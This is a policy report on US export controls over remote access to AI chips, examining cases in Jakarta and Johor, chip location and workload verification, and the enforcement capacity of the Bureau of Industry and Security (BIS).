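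Under the proposal, a Chinese developer that identified itself honestly could still have trained models on American clouds, unless BIS had blocked it or its country for a record of malicious use. The proposal applied to American providers but not to their foreign subsidiaries. It would have required a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia to prove its identity, but not one renting from an Indonesian company's own data centre. The November 2026 rule covers the Indonesian case but not the Virginian one.

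BIS has not finalised the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no further step since comments closed on 29 April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the resellers' checks. The 2021 order still stands, and a presidential notice published in March (Federal Register, 2026) lists it among the measures under a continuing national emergency over cyber attacks. BIS could therefore still finalise the proposal's identity checks.

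The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has introduced customer checks through its controls on chip exports. Its January 2026 policy on sales to China requires an exporter to certify that the Chinese recipient will screen its remote users. The exporter must also list the remote users from eight countries, including China, which for most Chinese data centres probably means nearly all their customers. The November 2026 rule requires much less detail but applies to data centres in every foreign country.

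Egan and Heim's threshold and record-keeping have therefore become part of US policy in some form. But cloud providers still have no general duty to report large customers to BIS, and no other country has joined the United States in a common scheme.

### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, housed in 32 racks of 72. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that traced the chips from California to Jakarta, where they were in place by October 2025.

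| Party | Part in the deal | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sold the chips to Aivres | Who Aivres was and who owned it |
| Aivres, a server maker in California | Built the racks, sold them for about $100 million and found INF Tech as a customer | The buyer, the site and the eventual user |
| Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company | Bought the racks and installed them in Jakarta | INF Tech's identity, because it had the customer before it bought the chips |
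| Fudan University in Shanghai | Reportedly had representatives at the negotiations | Whether its own researchers would use the chips |
| INF Tech | Signed the rental contract | What it was training, and for whom |

Nobody appears to have hidden the customer's identity. Indosat's chief executive said that all foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulation, and Nvidia said it had cleared its partners before they received any shipments. Lawyers considered the deal legal. A better identity check would not have stopped it, because a provider that correctly identified a Shanghai start-up then had no clear duty to turn it away.

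At about 2.6 million TPP (total processing performance) each, the 32 racks that INF Tech arranged to use through Indosat total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the remote access threshold. If Indosat is still providing that access, it needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

The case also shows that what a check finds depends on which facts it covers. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads Fudan's AI institute. A provider that looked only at his nationality would have missed the company's headquarters in Shanghai. Indosat had little reason to investigate its supplier, Aivres, although PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US blacklist since 2023, owned a third of Aivres's parent. In customer checks, each company looks at the next one in the chain towards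 the chips' user, and seldom at the one before.

The remaining uncertainty is what the chips are used for. INF Tech said that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Running at 40% of peak speed, 2,304 of these chips could complete 10^25 operations in about eight weeks, enough to train a large model for a bank or an army. Indosat could ask INF Tech how it was using the chips, but would need some form of technical monitoring to check the answer.

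### What a landlord in Johor could see

Identifying the customer is much harder in the case of Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The *New York Times* reported in November 2026 that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to YTL, a Malaysian company. According to Lowyat.NET's summary, *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, Alibaba committed to becoming a customer, and the cloud company used that commitment to raise money from investors, buy the chips and pay a data-centre owner to house them. Alibaba and its own customers then reportedly used the chips over cables from Malaysia to China through Singapore.

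YTL called the reports "completely untrue", according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. It said that it only provides colocation and that the November rule does not affect such services. This reading is plausible because BIS aims the licence requirement mainly at whoever supplies the chips or the computing. But relying on it carries some risk, because WilmerHale read the rule as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and a colocation provider that knows of a violation can be liable in any case.

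A landlord knows how large its tenant's operation is. Speedmatrix also leased 18 megawatts from another company, DayOne, enough to power roughly 13,000 H100s, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*. But power use doesn't show who is logging in. Network information might. The intelligence firm Infrawatch found that systems connected to YTL's network at the site carried Alibaba's name, which suggests who may have been using the chips but doesn't establish it.

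An ordinary ownership check on Speedmatrix would have led to Singapore. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* traces its ownership to Megaspeed and then Swiftdata, both Singaporean companies. Alibaba appears only in the financing. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* reports that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex, a Singaporean company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge is a good reason to ask who the computing is for, even though it doesn't make Apex an owner or necessarily give it control. A landlord could have found the pledge in Malaysian company records.

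Screening against lists would not have helped until November 2026, when BIS added Speedmatrix, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Site inspections might not have revealed much either. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had all carried out inspections, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Counting the chips can show that none were smuggled to China, but it can't detect remote use.

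Soon after the names were listed, DayOne told its lenders that it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, and Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every data centre in the country not to host or serve the seven companies. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February, before the listing but after the US investigation began. So landlords can act on information about a tenant's customers, even if they are badly placed to discover it themselves.

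### Demand that no single provider can see

A cloud provider sees only its own sales, however thorough its checks. If a company splits its demand among several providers, it looks like a mid-sized customer to each, and none of them knows the total. Tan lists this splitting among the main obstacles to cloud controls, along with shell companies that hide their owners.

To detect a company that splits its chips among several providers, somebody has to collect reports from all of them and add up the totals, because stricter checks at each provider can't reveal the split. This requires ownership information good enough to show when differently named customers belong to the same group. If providers reported only customers with 758 H100s or more, a company could hold 10,000 chips without appearing in any report by using 14 providers. With a reporting threshold of 100, it would need about a hundred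 providers, and negotiating with that many would be expensive and conspicuous. A lower threshold also means more reports on ordinary businesses for officials to read.

BIS does not collect such reports now. Chip suppliers can't provide this information either, because each one knows only about the data centres it sells to. Cloud companies could in theory compare customer lists, but they are competitors, and few customers would want them to.

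### How far the comparison with banks goes

Access Partnership's *US DoC Issues Proposed Rulemaking on Cybersecurity and AI for IaaS Providers* describes the 2024 proposal as mirroring anti-money-laundering practice, and much of that practice carries over. American banks also identify the people who own 25% of a corporate customer or control it, check riskier customers more closely, and keep monitoring customers after the account opens. Both industries can use the same company registers and commercial screening databases.

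Banks have more help, however. They report large cash transactions and suspicious activity to a bureau of the US Treasury, which can combine reports from different banks and may notice a customer who splits money among them. US law protects banks from lawsuits over those reports and lets them share some information with each other. Examiners also visit them regularly. Cloud providers have no equivalent system for AI computing. Morgan Lewis remark that data centres are neither the police nor financial institutions.

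A bank also knows the amount of every payment and usually the account at the other end, whereas a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but often not what they are computing or who receives the result. The Singaporean software firm in Johor could send a finished model to Shenzhen from an office computer, and the provider would have no record of it. In the 2024 proceedings, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the industry group i2Coalition, argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models when deciding what to report. That would keep costs down but would work worst with dishonest customers.

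In one respect, however, the cloud market for AI is easier to monitor than banking. A bank has to find a few suspicious accounts among millions, whereas renting a thousand advanced AI chips is a large purchase that a sales team normally negotiates. This difference favours thorough checks on a small number of customers over light checks on everyone.

### Privacy and confidentiality

By contrast, the 2024 proposal set no minimum amount of computing power and covered even free trials, so someone renting one small server for a website would have had to provide the same basic details as an AI developer. American customers would have had to provide them too, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking, although it would have had to verify only the foreign customers. A collection of names, payment details and login addresses on that scale would attract thieves and could be useful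 to governments for other purposes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some concessions on privacy. It did not require national identity numbers, it told providers to let only staff who needed the records see them, and it asked for suggestions on deleting data about customers who turned out to be American. When commenters raised European and Californian privacy law, BIS replied that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by exemptions, but it didn't name the exemptions in that reply. The reply would be of little help to a French provider that had to defend its records to a French regulator.

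The privacy objection is weaker against checks on large rentals of AI chips, because the customers are nearly always companies and their owners are often already in public registers. A provider can also establish who a customer is without reading its data or inspecting its models. But under the November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight, suppliers need information about whether "any" of a data centre's customers have owners in restricted countries. A provider might satisfy this by describing its checks and reporting the total computing power that such customers use, giving the names only to BIS, if it asks. BIS hasn't confirmed that this would be enough.

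Companies also worry about trade secrets. How many chips an AI developer rents, and when, can reveal that a new model is coming. Its chip supplier may also sell to its rivals, and its cloud provider may be building a competing model. An independent auditor could examine the customer list and tell the supplier only whether the data centre is below the threshold, which would keep most of this information private. The supplier would have to trust the auditor, and BIS would have to accept the arrangement.

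Customers outside the United States also have to consider what the US government might do with the information. Tan points out that US surveillance law already lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Tan thinks this could be a benefit of letting Chinese companies keep renting from those providers, but also that it is probably why those companies prefer data centres in other countries. The same law gives a German carmaker with no connection to China a reason to be careful about what its provider records.

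Chinese customers may be unable to cooperate fully even if they want to. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that a company in China may not be able to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to it. The firm suggests that each side instead promise to give the other accurate information needed to obey its own laws, without endorsing any country's rules. The provider would then be less certain about what its customer had agreed to.

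## What can be verified about chips and workloads

A regulator or cloud provider that doubts a customer's answers can check some things directly. Timing a chip's replies shows roughly where it is, and billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long. Power readings can often distinguish training a model from running one. None of these checks identifies the remote user.

### Timing a chip's reply

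Each advanced AI chip carries a unique secret key. To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server records how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time, and another chip can't answer because it lacks the key.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, which sets a maximum distance:

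distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is usually much closer, since cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. The check can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away.

For the data centre in Johor, the landmark could be in Singapore, across the strait. A 2-millisecond reply would put the chip within 200 km, whereas a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply would also rule out China, but the chip could be in Jakarta, and Indonesia has its own licence requirement. With a landmark in Hanoi, even a 2-millisecond reply would leave some doubt, because the Chinese border is less than 200 km away.

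Using several landmarks narrows the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one way to combine them, which uses past measurements to work out which places fit each landmark's delay and then picks the most likely place overall. This gives a best estimate, which is weaker evidence than a maximum distance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the whole approach as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

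Checking chips' locations is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks that measure how far away the chips are. They warn that unusually fast private links could make a chip look closer than it is, and that an attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify its measurements. More landmarks near risky borders and a register of where each chip should be would help.

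The register is also needed to detect smuggled chips that never contact a landmark. The only sign of such a chip is a missing reply, which nobody would notice without a list of the chips that should be replying. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't reply, so the check does not work during shipping, when diversion is easy.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a method that works without a network connection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a tenth of a large stock had gone missing, 30 requests would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Embassy staff would need to be able to recognise fake chips.

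Even a precise location check does not identify who is using a chip remotely. The racks that INF Tech used in Jakarta would have passed every timing check, because they were where the seller said they were.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Location checks have developed fairly quickly from a proposal into a product. Developers had demonstrated the method on H100s by September 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia has since confirmed that it is building a version that times chips' replies to its own servers, and Avellar and Grunewald report that it will appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's fleet-management software is opt-in, so an owner with something to hide can decline it, and it is most useful to an honest data centre that wants to reassure its supplier.

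The Chip Security Act could make verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, with a bipartisan companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Accounts of that version differ on how much it requires. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement for "mechanisms that implement location verification", using whatever techniques are feasible when the bill becomes law. ZDNet Korea stresses that the bill doesn't force companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch, and that it accepts existing security practices. Both accounts can be right if the Commerce Department may count a company's current procedures as a mechanism. The law's effect would then depend mostly on the department's rules, some of which the Secretary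 could waive to protect American competitiveness. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances were good. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, and that the administration had not endorsed the Act. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman approved the Act and two other measures on 3 December, and Eastland reports that the texts of all three had changed little.

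### From chip-hours to operations

A cloud provider already measures quantity, because it charges for it. Its software assigns chips to each account and records when the assignment starts and ends. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours gives chip-hours, and the provider doesn't have to look at the customer's data to know them. Converting them to total operations takes one more step:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

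Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days to train a model. That is 720,000 chip-hours, or about 2.6 billion chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of peak they would perform about 10^24.

For comparison, training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. INTELLECT-1, an example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 10^22 operations, so the customer's month of rental would be enough for about 17 such runs.

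The provider knows the chip-hours exactly, but it can only guess the share of peak performance unless it also records how busy the chips were. The bill reliably gives a maximum number of operations, which for this customer is 2.6 × 10^24 in 16-bit numbers, or twice that in 8-bit numbers. A bill can therefore prove that a customer stayed under a limit on total operations much more easily than it can prove the customer went over.

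The remote access rule requires less than this. Its threshold of 12 million TPP limits capacity, so the provider needs to know only the number and model of the chips each customer can use.

Regulators could check a provider's records through the audits Avellar and Grunewald propose, which compare assignment logs with invoices and usage data. They intended these audits for future limits on total operations, but the same records would serve for the November threshold. Electricity use is a poor substitute for these records because, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, total energy only weakly constrains estimates of how much computing a dishonest operator has done.

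### Telling training from running

Training a large model usually occupies the same group of chips, often thousands of them, for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. When a finished model is in use, each copy may need a single chip or perhaps a few hundred, copies exchange little data with each other, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity. A provider can often make a good guess at whether a customer is training or running a model from the size of the order and the traffic on its own network. This is harder for a customer with 1,000 chips, who might be training one model or running a hundred copies of a chatbot.

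Power use gives a finer signal of whether chips are training a model or running one. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time, then pause about once a second to exchange results. Their power draw falls by around 30% during each pause. Requests to a chatbot arrive at irregular times, so running a model usually doesn't produce this regular pattern.

Researchers have tried several ways of reading these signals. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the chip's built-in measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and trained software to recognise the patterns (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson also used a probe, but recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything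 that didn't resemble it (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single power meter for a whole building (2026). Each group also tried to disguise training as something else.

| Test | Data | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models | 98.2% correct; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 43% correct |
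| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% correct on ordinary work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | At least 99.9% of training flagged; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data in five-minute stretches | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of stretches detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

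These are strong results for such a young field, but the false alarms would add up in a real data centre. If a provider ran 1,000 ordinary jobs and 10 training jobs, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce about 31 false alarms alongside the 10 correct ones. At the rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, an inspector monitoring 2,000 chips separately would get about 230 an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Watching for longer helps. Kimpson and colleagues cut the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1% per day-long run by combining a day's readings, though only in simulation.

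It also matters who controls the sensor. Built-in readings suit a provider watching its tenants, because a tenant normally can't alter them. They are much less useful to a regulator watching the provider, because the provider's own software reports them. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it, and the probe tests covered only one chip. A meter on the building's supply is easier to protect, but it detects a rhythm in power use that some large batches of ordinary work also produce.

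In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise against the building meter required 93% more computing to reach the same result, in a trial with a very small model. Someone with plenty of rented chips might accept that, but a company that rents abroad because it is short of chips would lose much of the computing it was paying for.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training a model and running it may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models do more of their work while running. Some modern training already consists largely of running the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and then learns from the best ones. Epoch AI reports that for INTELLECT-2, a model trained this way, the chips producing attempts supplied four times as much computing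 as the chips doing the learning. A classifier might label most of that project's computing as ordinary use.

### Encrypted work

Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, although Tan notes that they have the technical ability. Encryption limits that ability. With confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, data and programs stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, and the provider has no key. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this protection.

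*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers devices that would copy random samples of the data passing between servers, including the programs sent to the chips. An inspector could in principle learn a lot from those samples, unless the servers encrypt what they send. The power tests don't read the data, so they should still detect that a customer is training a model, even when encryption hides what the model is being trained to do.

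### Training across distant sites

Rules that count chips at one site, or at sites that work as one, are based on the assumption that a large training run needs its chips close together. That assumption has weakened since 2023, because researchers have developed DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Epoch AI reports that combining changes every 500 steps cut the traffic between groups 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of groups, and going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing power.

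Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes another obstacle by letting groups of chips train without waiting for each other, so a slow or broken group no longer holds up the rest. The resulting models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, eight groups spent 80% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. Google has commercial reasons to want this technique, so it will probably spread whether or not anyone uses it to avoid export controls.

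The threat that decentralised training poses to the rules depends on who is doing it. As of December 2025, the largest runs by volunteers and small companies pooling chips over the public internet used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models, according to Epoch AI. The computing used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. Big developers can connect distant sites with much better links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first.

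The remote access rule is most vulnerable somewhere between these two cases, when a company rents a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that the new methods make such splitting significantly more feasible, but that it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. The groups that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so joint training can no longer be reliably detected by looking for constant heavy traffic between sites.

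Each site still trains in the usual way between exchanges, so its power use should still show the rhythm of training, but not the total size of the training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a single provider can fairly easily combine this information across its own data centres. Nobody yet does this across separate providers.

### Which legal tests a measurement can settle

| Legal test | What a measurement can establish |
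|---|---|
| The chip is in the licensed country | Usually yes, once the chip is online and if the border isn't too close |
| A customer can use more than 12 million TPP | Yes, from the provider's records, if they are honest |
| One customer has more than half of a data centre | Yes, from the same records |
| Separate sites work as one | Partly, from network settings and traffic |
| The customer's ultimate parent is in China | No |
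| The work is for military intelligence or weapons | No, though it may show that the customer is training a model |
| The chips serve only a recommender system | Hardly at all |

The quantity tests still depend on who the customer is, which no sensor can detect. A provider can count a customer's 1,000 H100s perfectly without knowing whether the customer is a company from a restricted country. That information has to come from company registers and contracts. Purpose is even harder to verify, since a military model and a commercial one can use the same amount of power. Avellar and Grunewald reach a similar ranking. They rate timing checks as highly effective, audits of computing supplied as moderately effective, and comparisons of a customer's stated purpose with its line of business as low in effectiveness.

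Kimpson's method might not catch hidden training under the recommender exemption, where the question is whether a customer does anything besides the permitted work. An inspector could record the retailer's recommender in Johor and flag any activity that didn't match the recording. But a recommender needs regular retraining, so the recording would have to include training, and Kimpson found that the monitor could then miss hidden training. It might still detect a very different kind of training, but nobody appears to have tested that on recommenders.

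## Enforcement capacity and record

In July 2026 BIS had 299 enforcement positions to police American exports of all products with both civilian and military uses, from machine tools to AI chips. Company registers and contracts can show who rents a chip, but someone has to read them. To enforce the remote access rule, BIS has to judge licence applications from data centres around the world, trace their customers' owners through several countries, and check applicants' claims. Its agents have no police powers in Johor, so they need the Malaysian government's consent to inspect a building there. Penalties for violations also have to be large enough to make other companies comply.

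### Staff, money and time

BIS head Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The table combines Kessler's figures for the enforcement unit with bureau-wide totals from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
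| Budget of the enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

BIS has already grown. It had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reports that a single officer once covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, and that the bureau's computer systems date from 2006 and 2008.

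It's hard to tell whether 669 is the right number of positions. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. It also found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Not all of that growth went towards policing chips, since BIS used much of the recent money to enforce controls on Russia and to set up an office for supply-chain security.

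Officials stationed abroad carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine and using the goods as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls these checks a critical element of the bureau's work. A visit can reveal that a buyer's office is empty, but it cannot reveal who is using the hardware remotely.

Licensing is slow too. An executive order from 1995 gives the government 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, though some delays don't count towards the limit. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, writes that processing times have risen steeply in the last few years. Nvidia said its applications to sell H200 chips to China took more than half a year. At that pace, a data centre that applied on the day the remote access rule took effect would get its answer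 in late May 2027, three months after the deadline for existing providers.

BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year under the new rule, according to ChinaTalk. That is only about two a week, but each could involve dozens of customers and their owners. The forecast looks low if it includes licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where almost every non-American buyer now needs one.

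### What BIS approved and what it sent back

ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed on 19 November 2026 that BIS had returned all the applications without action, which means it neither approved nor refused them and the companies can apply again. The companies had asked for about 22 times as many chips as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed one country by default.

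BIS had good grounds to refuse outright, because its January 2026 policy on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Returning the applications kept the chips out of those data centres just as well, at least for now, but set no precedent for how BIS would treat the next request.

BIS was more willing to approve deliveries to China itself, which the same policy allowed it to review case by case. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to Chinese customers, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. Tencent got all 150,000, although in January 2025 the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military.

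An approval rate of about a quarter suggests that BIS gave applications some scrutiny, but some of the approvals raise doubts about how closely it checked the companies involved. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that *New York Times* reporters visited offices in China belonging to two of these companies, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, and found them empty. The reporters needed only the addresses, but BIS officials need the Chinese government's agreement to inspect a site.

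Nvidia also applied in April 2026 to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed, which US authorities had been investigating for over a year. Nvidia and AMD stated in every application that the risk of diversion was low. Applicants have little reason to say otherwise, so BIS needs its own information to judge that risk.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is the Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore. ChinaTalk puts Megaspeed's reported purchases of Nvidia chips at $7.5 billion or more. At one point the company was due to rent 68.4 megawatts from Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia,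 enough for roughly 50,000 H100s.

US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared as going to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere, according to Global News. Most of the industry then thought that keeping such chips in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese companies was legal.

Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* and *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) give the main dates:

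- 2024: the Commerce Department's monitoring systems pick up signs of possible diversion, and the department opens an investigation.
- May 2025: investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview its chief executive. The Justice Department then takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
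- 13 November 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complains in public that the Commerce Department still hasn't blacklisted Megaspeed.
- 23 November 2026: BIS adds Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to the Entity List.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. When the government confirmed the criminal investigation in mid-November, it had announced no charges against Megaspeed. Alibaba says that the listing of its subsidiary Apex is "erroneous" because Apex has never diverted controlled chips, and that it will challenge the decision.

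Detection worked reasonably well in this case, but problems followed. BIS noticed Megaspeed within about a year of its founding, obtained the seller's records and got into the premises with Singapore's help. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission. If that is right, the department allowed a suspect to keep buying during the investigation.

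Nvidia's access to the investigators is also in question. According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Kessler allowed the lawyer to speak to enforcement officials about the Megaspeed investigation. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that the officials replied that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual". Their reply suggests that the enforcement staff resisted, and it is not evidence that Nvidia changed the outcome.

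Experts then disagreed about whether the listing had any effect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to more goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly all of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so McGuire thought Megaspeed could still buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that the worldwide direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips. This seems the better reading. If it is right, BIS will now presume refusal for licence applications involving Megaspeed that it would otherwise have reviewed case by case, and the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips.

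### What BIS can do to a foreign data centre

Suppose the Singaporean provider in Johor ignores the remote access rule and keeps renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer. BIS can't switch the chips off or send agents to remove them. It has three main ways to respond.

BIS can refuse licences for the provider's next chips, or notify suppliers that any shipment to the provider needs a licence. It needs no help from Singapore or Malaysia to do this, because the restrictions apply to Nvidia, AMD and the server makers.

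The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put the provider on the Entity List, which would mean that other American equipment and software, not only AI chips, would need licences. Landlords and lenders often want to stop doing business with a listed company. DayOne, for example, decided to end Speedmatrix's lease. BIS also mentions temporary export prohibitions for foreigners who help to evade the rule.

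The third option is a fine. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, BIS's enforcement chief, Peters (2026), told Congress that the maximum fine was too low to deter violators. Peters put it at about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. At $2 per chip per hour, the provider in Johor would earn about $17.5 million a year from the 1,000 chips. If BIS treated a year's rent as the value of the transaction, it could fine the provider up to $35 million. But a provider that kept 40% of its revenue as profit would still expect to make money if its chance of being caught and fined was below 20% (0.4 ÷ 2). It might also have no assets in the United States for the government to seize.

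Kessler reported that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and in February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million. The large settlements Kessler listed concerned chipmaking equipment, design software, and car software and electronics. None involved a data centre renting out AI chips. For chip smuggling, the government has relied more on criminal prosecution, charging 17 defendants in six investigations by November 2026. Prosecutors would find it harder to bring such a case against the managers of a Singaporean company who never travel to the United States.

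For most providers, the most serious threat is therefore the loss of future supply. If the provider in Johor had 10,000 H100s and planned to add the equivalent of 10,000 more each year, three years without deliveries would leave it with a quarter of its intended computing power. Its old chips would also be worth less to customers, since one B200 already does more than twice as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100.

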